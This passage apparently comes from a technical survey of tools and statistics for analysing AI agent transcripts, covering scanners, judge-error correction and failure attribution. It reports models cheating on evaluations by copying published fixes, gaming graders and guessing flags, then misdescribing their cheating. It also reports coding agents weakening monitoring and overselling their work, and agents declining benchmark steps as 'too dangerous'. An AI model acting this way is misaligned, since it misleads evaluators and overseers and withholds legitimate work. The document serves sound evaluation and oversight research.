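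The first published study used InterCode, a set of beginners' hacking exercises in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI's GPT-4o made five attempts at each of 79 tasks and succeeded in 68.6% of them. When Meng and colleagues used Docent to group the reasons the agent got stuck, many involved missing programs. They installed 14 software packages and turned on network access, and the success rate rose to 78%. Transluce credited the packages alone in its short announcement, but at least one task also needed the network.

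The agent never solved the remaining eleven tasks. Four were broken, including one that required identifying the owner of an internet address that had since changed hands. The agent solved five of the other seven after the researchers gave it a hint or edited its code. In one case they only had to suggest that some numbers might use a different encoding. This shows the agent was close to a solution, though not that it would have succeeded alone.

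Resuming from a checkpoint can also test an explanation. On Cybench, a harder set of hacking challenges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one task after reading a configuration file that contained the flag. From the transcript, the researchers suspected that this leak mattered, so they removed the flag from the tool's output and resumed the run. The agent failed in all ten attempts, which confirmed their suspicion. A company can do this safely in a test environment, but it can't roll back a real payment service to see whether the agent would refund order A the second time.

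Meng and colleagues acknowledged that Docent's summaries often contained false positives in 2025. Later versions make the analysis easier to check. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (June 2026) presented a framework for this. According to Transluce's documentation page *Analysis Plans*, users can apply a written rubric to each transcript separately, then group the results, and they can see the inputs and prompts for both steps. An investigating agent can also work through a whole collection and cite the runs behind each claim.

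Investigators used Docent to examine why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* attributes the drop to time-outs, which ended 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's. A developer who saw only the scores might have concluded that the new model was less capable.

### Inspect Scout

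The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for running scanners over thousands of transcripts. A scanner is a rule or a model prompt that searches for one defined behaviour. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* documents the process, which a company could use to look for past refunds of the wrong order:

1. **Load the transcripts.** Scout reads logs from the Inspect testing framework and imports runs from Arize Phoenix, MLflow, Claude Code and several other sources. A filter can limit the scan to one set of tasks.
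2. **Write a scanner.** The user writes a question and chooses a type of answer. Here the question could be "Did the agent refund an order other than the one the customer named?", with yes or no as the answer. For fixed phrases, a text search is enough.
3. **Validate it.** People label some transcripts by hand, and Scout compares their labels with the scanner's answers.
4. **Scan the collection.** Scout processes 25 transcripts at a time by default and can resume an interrupted scan.
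5. **Review the results.** A viewer displays each answer with the scanner's explanation and links to the messages it cites.

Scout can't answer this question from a trace with only OpenTelemetry's default fields, because they don't identify the order.

### How evaluators build a scanner

Evaluators from AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the research group METR and four other organisations have published a common procedure, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026). They advise researchers to define their purpose, organise the logs, read some of them, narrow the question to signals that a transcript can contain, build a scanner, and validate it before using the results. They suggest reading successful runs with suspiciously few steps, runs that stopped near a limit, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

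Their main example began with unexpectedly low scores on hacking challenges. Reading some of the failures showed that agents had declined important steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. The researchers first searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few cases but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. They then wrote a scanner that asked a model to choose between no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and persistent refusal.

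Early versions of the scanner sometimes continued the hacking challenge instead of grading it, so the researchers made the scanner's task clearer in the prompt. The guide also recommends asking a scanner to cite the relevant passages, as Petri's judge does, because models sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript.

On 400 transcripts labelled by a researcher, the scanner separated refusals from other runs with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.998 out of 1. It chose the correct category out of the four 99.0% of the time. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner model in one sentence and Claude Sonnet 4 in the next, so it is unclear which model produced these scores. While reviewing the results, the researchers noticed agents that gave up by claiming a task was unsolvable. They widened the definition of indirect refusal and checked the new scanner against the same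 validation set. New transcripts would have been a fairer test, because the old ones had prompted the change.

### Cheating found in the logs

CAISI searched its old test logs for two kinds of cheating: finding the solution somewhere it should not have been available, and satisfying the automatic grader without doing the task. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system of three reviewer models. Each receives the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known tricks with examples, and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counted a detection when the average rating was at least 5, and people checked every case of successful cheating.

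The successful cases were few. On Cybench, GPT-5 used answers or walkthroughs from the internet to solve a challenge three times, and o3 did so once. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software, o3 copied from newer versions of the code in two of 498 tasks, and o4-mini passed five tasks by writing code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem. In another benchmark, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server through a particular vulnerability but instead flooded it with random data, which the grader accepted. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. When CAISI searched for guessed flags on Cybench, it found that every model had guessed on at least one task and that none of the guesses were right.

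According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, it helped to start with reviewers that flagged too much, such as every internet search. People could remove false alarms later but might never learn of a trick that the reviewers didn't flag. The reviewers were also much more reliable when they were given the intended solution. CAISI has since moved its coding tests offline and rewritten unclear rules. One old rule had banned looking up "any additional information" about a vulnerability, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the affected program's source code. The clearer rules also reduced false alarms.

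Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will perform elsewhere, in reply to the objection that a shortcut also shows ability and that only the result matters in real work. An agent that copies a published fix has shown that it can search, but it can't copy a fix for a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

By 2026, the result of an evaluation could depend on how cheating was counted. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the time humans need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours when they were discarded, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

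In July, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it analysed had tried to cheat on hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1%. AISI calls its rates lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases. When asked afterwards, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. A scanner therefore has to read the tool calls as well as the agent's account of the run.

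### Larger audits

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) describe two 2025 audits that each covered thousands of runs. Researchers at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard collected 21,730 runs and used Docent to discover that one agent's setup leaked test data. AISI's audit, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, covered 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 hacking tasks. One model had refused about 30% of the tasks by entering its refusal as the answer, and a simple pass rate would make these refusals look like a lack of skill.

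Mohl and colleagues used Scout to look for four kinds of flaw in benchmarks: leaked answers, tool failures, answers that are easy to guess, and unclear answer formats. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, GPT-5.4 was supposed to run three programs and read the labels off a chart. It found the labels in the chart's source code and never ran the programs. In another task, "light blue" was marked wrong because the expected answer was "blue". On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the official fix in the project's history and copied it, including the comments.

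The same methods work on everyday sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined nearly 5,000 coding sessions from the SWE-chat collection. In 1.9% of them, the agent seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission, and in 1.8% it seriously oversold its work. A judge model with a 2% false-alarm rate could produce such figures even if none of the cases were real. However, among 3,671 sessions from Transluce, the rate of weakened monitoring rounded to zero. If the same judge assessed both collections and they are similar enough, false alarms probably don't explain the rate of weakened monitoring in SWE-chat.

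An audit of past runs can find a loophole only after an agent has tried to use it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) proposes searching for loopholes beforehand with an agent called BenchJack. BenchJack inspects a benchmark and tries to build an exploit that earns the highest score without solving any task.

### Checking a scanner against human labels

To validate a scanner, people have to label some transcripts it flagged, to see how many alarms are false, and some it didn't, to find failures it missed. Failures are usually rare, so a purely random sample may contain hardly any. Mohl and colleagues therefore aimed to label 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, then weighted the results to match the whole collection.

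The weighting makes a large difference. Suppose a scanner for wrong refunds reads 10,000 transcripts and flags 600. People label 200 of the flagged transcripts and 1,200 of the others:

| Group | Transcripts | Labelled | Wrong refunds among those labelled | Estimated wrong refunds in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 200 | 104 | 312 |
| Not flagged | 9,400 | 1,200 | 10 | 78 |

The scanner caught an estimated 312 of 390 wrong refunds, a recall of 0.80. Counting only the labelled cases would overstate recall at 104 of 114, or 0.91, because the sample contains a third of the flagged transcripts but only an eighth of the others. The scanner's specificity, the share of clean transcripts it leaves unflagged, is about 9,322 of 9,610, or 0.97.

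Even 1,400 labels leave considerable uncertainty. The estimate of missed refunds depends on only ten cases, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.68 to 0.89. Mohl and colleagues had the same difficulty measuring GPT-5.4's recall for tool failures, which was 0.74 with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 1.00. Its specificity was 0.89. Sonnet 4.6, with the same prompt, had a recall of only 0.17. Command errors are common in these transcripts, and the scanners often lacked the context to tell whether an error was a flaw or part of the task.

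Human labels can be wrong too. Dubois and colleagues recommend that labellers work without seeing the scanner's answers. In the final test by Mohl and colleagues, the labellers could see them. This may have helped the labellers find flaws they would have overlooked, but it may also have biased their labels towards the scanner's answers and made the scanner look more accurate.

Precision is a poor guide to how a scanner will perform on another collection. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks and checked its detector on 53 hand-labelled runs. Precision was 0.94, but 38 of the 53 contained the copying it was meant to detect. The detector wrongly flagged two of the 12 runs in which the agent had worked out the answer itself. At that error rate, fewer than one flag in five would be correct in a collection where only 5% of runs involved copying.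 Twelve runs are too few for a reliable estimate, but the example shows why recall and specificity are more useful for predicting performance on other collections.

### From flags to an estimated rate

A scanner's flags consist of the failures it catches and the clean transcripts it flags by mistake:

flagged share = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

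true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to judge models. With 6% of transcripts flagged, a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, the estimated failure rate is 0.03 / 0.77, or about 3.9%. This matches the 390 wrong refunds in the table, so the formula adds nothing for a collection that people have already sampled. The company can use it in later months, when it has new flags but no new labels. If the flagged share rose from 6% to 8%, the estimated failure rate would rise from 3.9% to 6.5%.

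The formula can also give impossible answers. The scanner is expected to flag 3% of clean transcripts by mistake, so if it flagged only 2% of all transcripts, the estimate would be −1.3%. The most likely reasons are chance or an inaccurate value for specificity.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate also becomes unstable when the denominator is small. Sonnet 4.6's scanner for tool failures had a specificity of 0.92 and a denominator of only 0.09. The corrected rate would be 11% if the scanner flagged 9% of transcripts, and 22% if it flagged 10%.

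If a scanner flags nothing, correcting its flag rate reveals little about how often agents fail. Mohl and colleagues calculate that, at a recall of 0.5, about 120 transcripts without a flag can rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. At a recall of 0.2, about 300 are needed. The calculation assumes that the scanner is equally likely to catch every failure. In practice, it may catch one kind reliably and never catch another, so *Catching One in Five* treats a near-zero flag rate from a judge with low recall as uninformative.

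The company can reuse the formula only if the scanner's error rates stay the same. Suppose the company adds a new tool whose messages confuse the scanner, and specificity falls from 0.97 to 0.95. The flagged share would rise to about 7.9% with no increase in wrong refunds, and the formula with the old values would give an apparent failure rate of 6.4%. Mohl and colleagues had a similar problem when they applied their scanners to conversations with customers, which the development data had not included. GPT-5.4 mistook the customer's messages for leaked information. The company therefore needs to label a new sample after a change to the agent, its tools or the scanner's model, before it compares one month with the next.

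## Finding the step that caused a failure

A scanner can find the runs in which an agent refunded the wrong order, but the company still has to decide what to fix. It could change the agent's instructions, the tool that lists order references, or the refund tool. The best choice depends on where the failure began.

### The decisive step

Most researchers look for the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, define it through an imagined experiment. Everything before step *t* stays the same, a correct action replaces the one at step *t*, and the agents continue from there. If *Z*(*t*) is 1 when the corrected run succeeds and 0 when it fails, then

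decisive step = the smallest *t* for which *Z*(*t*) = 1

In the refund run, correcting either the reference picked at step 2 or the refund call at step 5 would have sent the money to the right customer. Step 2 is the decisive step because it comes earlier.

The definition works only when one correction is enough to prevent the failure. If the agent picks order B and the refund tool also has a bug that doubles every refund, correcting either error alone still leaves a wrong refund, so the run has no decisive step. In other runs, correcting either of two errors would be enough, for example when the agent picks the wrong reference and then skips a check that would have caught it. The decisive step is then the choice of reference, because it came earlier, although the company may find it easier to enforce the check.

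The definition also leaves unclear what counts as a correction. The agent did nothing wrong at step 1, but a better version of that step could include a note on which reference belongs to order A, and the run might then succeed. Read literally, the definition would make step 1 decisive. People who label runs can avoid this by considering only steps that contain an error, but an automatic method that tries to improve every step may still pick step 1.

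Agents sometimes recover from a mistake, so in *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) look for the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. In one run from the Who&When collection, the original label points to an error that the coordinating agent later overcame by switching from a web-browsing agent to one that reads files. Barke and colleagues chose a later step, where an invented file or path made the run unrecoverable.

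Annotators can agree well if they share detailed guidelines. Three people labelled 30 of the AgentRx runs, and their average agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.89 out of 1. Labels elsewhere are less consistent. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) examines a trace in which a model repeatedly called a tool with malformed arguments. The trace's annotators blamed the tool at steps 4 and 5 and the model at steps 6 and 7, although the fault was the same each time.

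### Reading the trace

The simplest method gives a model the whole trace and asks it to identify the decisive step. This takes one call, but the model may overlook details in a long trace, and some traces exceed the amount of text it can process.

A model can instead look for the error one step at a time. It reads the request and the first step and decides whether the error is there. If not, it receives the next step as well, and so on until it reports an error. The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of steps checked. If the model wrongly flags 5% of correct steps and the error is at step 20, the chance of reaching that step without a false alarm is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%.

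Repeatedly halving the trace takes fewer model calls than checking every step. The model decides whether the error is in the earlier or later half, then divides that half again until one step remains. But one wrong choice permanently rules out the step that contains the error. If each choice is right 90% of the time, all six choices will be right only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). The earlier choices may also be the hardest, because the visible damage is often in the later half when the error that caused it is in the earlier half.

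### Checking each step separately

AgentRx, developed at Microsoft, checks the log for rule violations before a model decides which step caused the failure. It converts the log to a common format and generates general rules from the tools' specifications and from the company's policy, if there is one. At each step it adds rules based on what has happened so far. Each rule has a condition for when it applies and a statement that must then be true. Code checks the rules where possible, and a model checks the rest. A judge model then receives the violations, with the evidence for each, and picks the earliest step that explains the failure.

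In one example, a shopping agent says 11 T-shirt options are available. AgentRx creates a rule that counts the options in the tool's response and finds a different number. For the refund run, a rule could require the agent to handle only the order the customer named. If the list of references doesn't show which order each one belongs to, the rule can't detect the problem before step 4, when the lookup returns the record of order B. The judge would then have to trace the mismatch back to step 2.

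AgentRx sometimes fails to find the step that caused a failure. In one run, the agent wrongly assumed it had downloaded a PDF, but AgentRx identified the cause as a safety block at step 51, which was a later consequence of that mistake.

Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx on 170 failed runs from 11 kinds of task. They report an average improvement of 75% over an adapted version of an older method. The gains are smaller when AgentRx is compared with the same judge model without the extra evidence. Step accuracy, the share of runs for which a method names the correct step, rose from 29.9% to 42.7% in retail customer service, or about five more correct answers in 39 runs. On web and file tasks, it rose from 32.6% to 36.4%. Wrong answers on those tasks also came closer, with the average distance from the correct step falling from 22.5 steps to 12.4.

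The span-by-span framework of Madvil and colleagues, published in May 2026, divides the work further by having a model score each span separately. For a model call, it rates the reasoning and how well the output follows instructions, and looks for errors and evasive answers. For a tool call, it checks for errors and judges whether the call achieved its purpose. By default, if one span fails, every span above it in the tree fails too. Other checks examine the whole run for problems that no single span reveals, such as repeated calls or an abandoned plan.

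Checks on single spans and checks on the whole run can find different problems in the same trace. In one example, an agent had to find airflow figures in a YouTube video but made them up. Both kinds of check caught the invented figures. The single-span checks also caught a malformed tool call, and the whole-run checks also caught the poor search and the repeated failed calls.

### Replaying the run with one change

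A judge that reads a finished transcript can't distinguish an error that caused the failure from one that merely happened in the same run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that establishing the cause requires an experiment in which the investigator restores the agent's state partway through the run, changes only the suspected cause and lets the agent continue. They had two language models review 41 papers on agent failures, and the models found at most three in which researchers restored a working state and continued the same agent.

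Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, use replay to label failed runs automatically:

1. An analyser model receives the run, any error messages and the correct solution.
2. Starting at the opening step, it proposes a small correction that should not give away the solution.
3. The agents replay the rest of the run from the corrected step.
4. If the run now succeeds, that step becomes the label. If not, the analyser moves on to the next step of the original run.

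AgenTracer also corrupts one step in successful runs and keeps the runs that then fail, because the corrupted step is known to have caused the failure. The resulting set of more than 2,000 labelled runs was used to train AgenTracer-8B, a small model that diagnoses new failures by reading the log. Feeding its diagnoses back to existing groups of agents improved their performance by 4.8% to 14.2%, so the diagnoses were at least useful. However, an analyser that has the solution could put a hint into an early step that contained no error, and the label would then point to a step before the actual error.

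*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replays only suspected steps. It diagnoses a likely step, replays the run with a repair, and uses the result to revise the diagnosis. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the repair is a message inserted into the recorded conversation. In the refund run, the message could be an instruction at step 2 to check which customer each reference belongs to. As controls, Lin and colleagues also tried messages with no useful content and messages at the wrong step.

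Testing a repair requires a control, which is a replay with nothing changed, because the agent might have succeeded without the repair. Suppose the agent picks the wrong order in only 5% of runs. If the company replays the run from just before step 2, the agent will probably refund order A anyway, so a repair that does nothing would seem to work. It is more informative to replay the run many times from different points. If about 5% of replays starting just before step 2 fail, and nearly all of those starting just after it fail, the failure began at step 2.

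*Before the Fall* applies this idea by comparing the chance of failure at a given point with the chance at the start. It found a clear point of failure in 13 of 25 failed runs by agents using Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models. Five others were failures from the start, which suggests the agent couldn't do the task, and the remaining seven gave unstable results. A tool that always reports one step as the cause would hide the differences between these three groups.

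The restored state also has to match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this without a language model, by running fixed actions in a simulated environment whose tools failed at random. They saved 24 states, restored several copies of each and let them continue. The copies of each state always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when the failure rate was 20%. The saved states had omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers, and adding it removed every difference. The final scores had matched throughout, so checking only the outcome would have missed the problem.

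A company should therefore replay the unchanged run before it tests a repair. It also needs a test copy of its order database. If the company edits the transcript to show order A but leaves order B refunded in the database, the agent will continue from a situation that could not have occurred.

### Cost on a 40-step trace

The estimates below assume that each of the 40 steps has one model call and one tool call, that the decisive step is step 20, and that replayed runs also last 40 steps. They also assume that each method finds the right step and that each check in the span-by-span framework takes one call.

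| Method | Model calls | What the calls do |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 1 | Read the trace and name a step |
| Halving | 5 or 6 | Choose one half each time |
| Step by step | 20 | Check each step up to the error |
| REFLECT with one suspected step | About 23 | Diagnose, replay 21 steps and revise the answer |
| AgentRx with new rules at each step | 42 or more | Create general rules, create rules for 40 steps, give a verdict, and check any rules that code can't |
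| Span by span | About 244 | Make four checks per model call, two per tool call and four on the whole run |
| AgenTracer's replay | About 610 | Propose 20 corrections and replay 590 steps |

The number of calls is only a rough guide to how much computation a method needs. Going step by step takes 20 calls, but each call repeats the earlier steps, so the model processes about five times as much text as in a single pass. The span-by-span framework makes many more calls, but most are short. AgenTracer uses its compute-heavy replay only to create training data, and the trained model then analyzes each new log without replay.

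Having a model read the trace is much cheaper than having a person do it. With GPT-5, Barke and colleagues paid $0.05 per run for a judge alone and $0.18 for a version of AgentRx that generates its rules from the whole trace at once. Their human annotators needed about 22 minutes per run. A company with 20 failed runs a day would pay $3.60 a day for AgentRx, or pay people for more than seven hours of work. Replay costs more than reading with a model, mainly because someone has to build and maintain an environment where the agent can safely repeat its actions.

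### Results on Who&When

Who&When, released in 2025, contains failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, some designed automatically and others built by hand. People labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. In the AgenTracer paper, Zhang and colleagues cite early tests in which strong reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, scored below 10%.

By 2026, the best methods did much better. ReCast runs the trace through an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, and records the model's internal activations at each step instead of asking it for an answer. A small network, trained on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs, then ranks the steps by how likely they are to be the origin of the failure. Jin and colleagues compared ReCast with several other methods, including CHIEF, which builds a graph of how the steps depend on each other and works backwards through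 it. *RAFFLES* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports separate results for a judge based on Claude Sonnet 4 that checks its diagnosis over several rounds.

| Method | Step accuracy, automatically designed systems | Step accuracy, hand-built systems |
|---|---|---|
| Always name the opening step | 16.1% | 1.7% |
| Name a random step | 16.4% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole trace | 27.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32.0% | 19.0% |
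| AgenTracer-8B | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| CHIEF | 39.8% | 24.1% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| RAFFLES | 51.6% | 27.6% |

RAFFLES has the highest score on the automatically designed systems, and ReCast has the highest on the hand-built ones. Both were still wrong about two thirds of the time or more on the hand-built systems. That group has only 58 runs, so ReCast's lead over CHIEF is about five runs.

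### Results on TRAIL

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) annotates 841 errors in 148 OpenTelemetry traces that include fields from OpenInference. Some traces come from a group of agents that answers research questions from the GAIA benchmark, and the rest from a single agent that repairs software in SWE-bench. The annotations give each error's span, type, evidence and impact. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched both the annotated span and error type only 11% of the time.

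The span-by-span framework did much better. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, 82.3% of the spans it flagged in the research traces matched an annotated error, as did 86.0% in the software traces. When GPT-5.4 read each whole trace at once, the figures were 29.2% and 7.0%, and 22.6% of the software traces were too long for it to process. The framework matched both the span and the error type for 61.6% of the errors it flagged in the research traces and 63.8% in the software traces. Madvil and colleagues work at Deepchecks, a company that makes evaluation software, but they used the same model in both conditions, so the comparison is good evidence that dividing up the trace helps.

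These scores give the share of flagged spans that were correct, so missed errors don't lower them. Annotators found errors in 575 of TRAIL's 1,987 spans, so flagging spans at random would be right about 29% of the time. GPT-5.4's 7.0% on the software traces is far below that. This may be because a model reading the whole trace has to copy a span's 16-character identifier exactly, while the framework already has the identifier of the span it is checking. Part of the gap between their scores may therefore come from copying errors rather than from a difference in understanding the failure.

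TRAIL also differs from Who&When in covering every error in a run rather than the decisive one, as *DCFA* (2026) explains. The average trace in TRAIL contains 5.7 errors, so a tool could find all of them and still leave the company unsure which one caused the wrong refund.

### Why a high score can mislead

Some benchmarks give credit for naming the right agent even if the step is wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that naming the agent is always easier than naming the step, because one agent may act many times in a run. On the AgentRx benchmark's web and file tasks, AgentRx named the right agent in 71.2% of runs but the right step in about 36%. If one agent does all the work, as in the refund run, naming it requires no diagnosis.

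Short runs make the right step easier to guess. AgentRx scored 82.5% on Flash, a system that investigates faults in cloud services, but the judge alone scored 80.2%, and the median Flash run in the benchmark had only three steps. On Who&When, ReCast's 33.3% on hand-built systems is arguably a better result than its 45.4% on automatically designed systems, because the first is nearly six times the random score and the second is less than three times.

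Artificial faults can also inflate scores. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by exactly replaying part of a successful run and then inserting one error. AgentChaosBench, the benchmark from *When Agentic Executions Fail*, also relies on injected faults. Inserting errors avoids disputes over labels, but real failures may involve several errors that developed gradually. On Who&When Pro, ReCast scored 91.4% after training on other runs from the same collection, so it may partly have learned to recognize inserted errors. GPT-5.6 Luna, which had no such training, scored 63.6% when it went through each run step by step, about twice its score on the automatically designed systems in Who&When. Random guessing scored 25.7%, which suggests that many of the runs are short.

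TraceElephant and TelemetrySuffBench vary how much information the trace contains, which also affects scores. A company's own traces may contain less information than those in a benchmark, and its agents may fail in other ways, so it should test a diagnostic tool on its own failures. At 22 minutes each, labelling 50 failed runs would take about 18 hours. If the tool identified the right step in 20 of them, its true accuracy would probably lie between 28% and 54%.

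## Whether common tracing standards improve detection

A common standard such as OpenTelemetry's conventions could directly help people detect agent failures by prompting developers to record facts that they would otherwise leave out. It could also help indirectly, because shared field names could let companies reuse each other's detection rules, tools and collections of failed runs. A standard might provide one benefit without the other. Researchers have tested the direct benefit more thoroughly, although mostly for finding the origin of a failure rather than noticing it.

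### Six versions of each run

Zhu and Pu designed TelemetrySuffBench to measure how much a diagnosis depends on what the trace records. The benchmark has 312 simulated runs like the one in the refund example, in which an agent has to update one ticket, document or order. In 216 runs, one of nine components, such as planning or memory, introduced the wrong reference. The other 96 runs had no fault.

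Zhu and Pu produced six versions of every trace and asked five language models whether each run had failed and, if so, at which step the failure began. They scored detection by F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Version | What it keeps | Detection F1 | Correct originating step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything except the labels | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
| Content redacted | Identities, event types, statuses and links, with all content blanked out | 78.9–100% | At most 0.5% |
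| Metadata | Identities, event types, statuses, links, tool names and tool arguments | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |
| Structural | Identifiers, order, event types, statuses and links | 82.7–100% | 0% |
| OpenTelemetry-compatible | Generic fields for identity, tools, observations, status and links | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |
| OpenInference-compatible | The same generic fields | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |

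With the OpenTelemetry or OpenInference version, the models detected nearly every failure but almost never found its origin. With the OpenTelemetry version, they named the update of the wrong record as the origin in 99.0% of faulty runs. In the refund example, this would mean blaming the refund tool at step 5 for the choice the agent made at step 2.

Because 69% of the runs were faulty, a model that called every run faulty would have had an F1 of 82%. The lowest scores for the structural and redacted versions are therefore not real evidence that the models detected faults. Results also varied by model: with full traces, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each found the right step in 97.2% of faulty runs, while Qwen 3.7 Max found it in 33.8%.

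### The fields that identify the origin

In a second test, Zhu and Pu sorted the trace contents into seven groups and removed one group at a time. Removing the decision content, which here means the chosen reference and its type, reduced every model's accuracy at identifying the originating step to zero. Removing the provenance fields, which include the list that links references to records, reduced it to between 9.0% and 66.0%.

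Accuracy was 86.1% to 100% when the trace contained only four groups of information: the identity of each component, the decisions, the provenance, and the expected and actual results in the final check. Four of the five models did at least as well without the tools' inputs and state changes as with the full trace. Zhu and Pu suggest that extra detail about later events can lead a model away from the failure's origin. For the refund agent, a recorder should probably keep the chosen reference, the step that chose it, and the list that links references to orders. These take much less space than the full text of every prompt and expose less about the customer.

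Better models could not have fixed the zero. Zhu and Pu built the faulty runs in pairs that had the same task, tools and outcome but different origins. Suppose the planning component chose the wrong reference in run *a*, and the memory component supplied it in run *b*. Let *R* be the record that remains after someone removes the reference, and let *D* be any method of diagnosis. The two records are identical, so

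*D*(*R*(*a*)) = *D*(*R*(*b*))

Even a method given both possible origins would average only 50%. The five models scored zero because they nearly always chose the later step that first used the reference.

The same thing happened with another kind of fault, in which a component accepted evidence without reconciling it with the other evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol found the origin in 23 of 25 such runs with the full trace, and in none without the decision content. Even without that content, it correctly judged whether a run had a fault in 96.7% of cases.

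### Limits of the experiment

Every workflow in TelemetrySuffBench ended with a check that exposed the mismatch, so the models only had to read its result. An agent that refunds the wrong order and reports success, with no check afterwards, would leave no such result. The detection scores of 99.5% and above therefore don't show how well standard traces reveal silent failures, the ones operators most need help with.

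The compatible versions also left out message and tool content, which both standards allow. An operator who recorded that content would have a trace closer to the full version. Zhu and Pu used the same cautious set of fields for both standards, so their results can't show which standard is better.

A larger gap is that the experiment compares detailed records with sparse ones, not developers who follow a standard with developers who don't. The full trace could use OpenTelemetry's format throughout, and a developer who follows no standard might save the chosen reference in a custom field or save only error messages. The experiment does show that a company can adopt a standard format, keep only the generic fields, and be unable to explain its failures from the traces.

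### Failures that nobody planted

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied TraceElephant, a collection of 220 runs in which agents had failed on their own. The runs come from three agent systems that answered research questions or repaired software. A relay captured every request to the model and every reply, so the traces include the model's inputs as well as its outputs at each step. Experts labelled the step at which each failure became unavoidable.

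Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the traces and measured how often two methods named the right step. One method gave a model the whole trace at once, and the other used an agent that could search the trace.

| What the trace included | Whole trace at once | Agent that searches the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 28% | 30% |
| No background information | 21% | 23% |
| No inputs | 18% | 19% |
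| Neither | 16% | 17% |

The background information covers the task, the agents' settings and the design of the system. Removing only the inputs lowered the first method's accuracy by ten percentage points, a loss of more than a third of its correct answers. An agent's output often looks the same whatever the agent knew. For example, if an agent passes on the reference to order B, an investigator needs to see the input to tell whether the agent ignored a clear label or never received one. OpenTelemetry's default fields do not include that input.

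The Who&When collection contains only outputs. Chen and colleagues judged that developers can't reliably find the responsible step in at least 21% of its 184 failures. Some of the low scores on that benchmark may therefore come from gaps in the records rather than from poor diagnostic methods.

Even with complete traces, both methods named the wrong step in about 70% of runs, and replaying parts of the run raised accuracy only to 33%. The experts' agreement on the step was 0.64, where 1 is perfect, before they discussed the uncertain cases. Zhu and Pu tested their own five models on 218 of these runs. The models found the right step in 9.6% to 24.3% of them when given the content, and in none without it. TraceElephant contains only failed runs, so it can't be used to measure detection.

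Some useful facts have no agreed field. Steinder and Franke point out that OpenTelemetry's spans capture neither the sources behind an agent's reasoning nor how fresh its memories are. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) describes tests with hidden faults, such as a program that silently replaces another or a trigger that fires several turns later. Ordinary logs of tool calls, inputs, outputs and errors captured 25% of the relevant state, while logs with extra fields for registrations, triggers and the spread of effects captured 75%. These percentages measure what the logs contained, so they don't show how many more causes an investigator would find.

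### Permission to act

A missing field can also prevent detection. An agent may work for several people at once, each of whom has given it a different permission, or "delegation". Mishra and Sharad (2026) argue in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that ordinary traces and audit logs can't show which delegation covers which action. A delegation can last for many runs and pass from one agent to another, while a trace follows only the chain of calls within a run.

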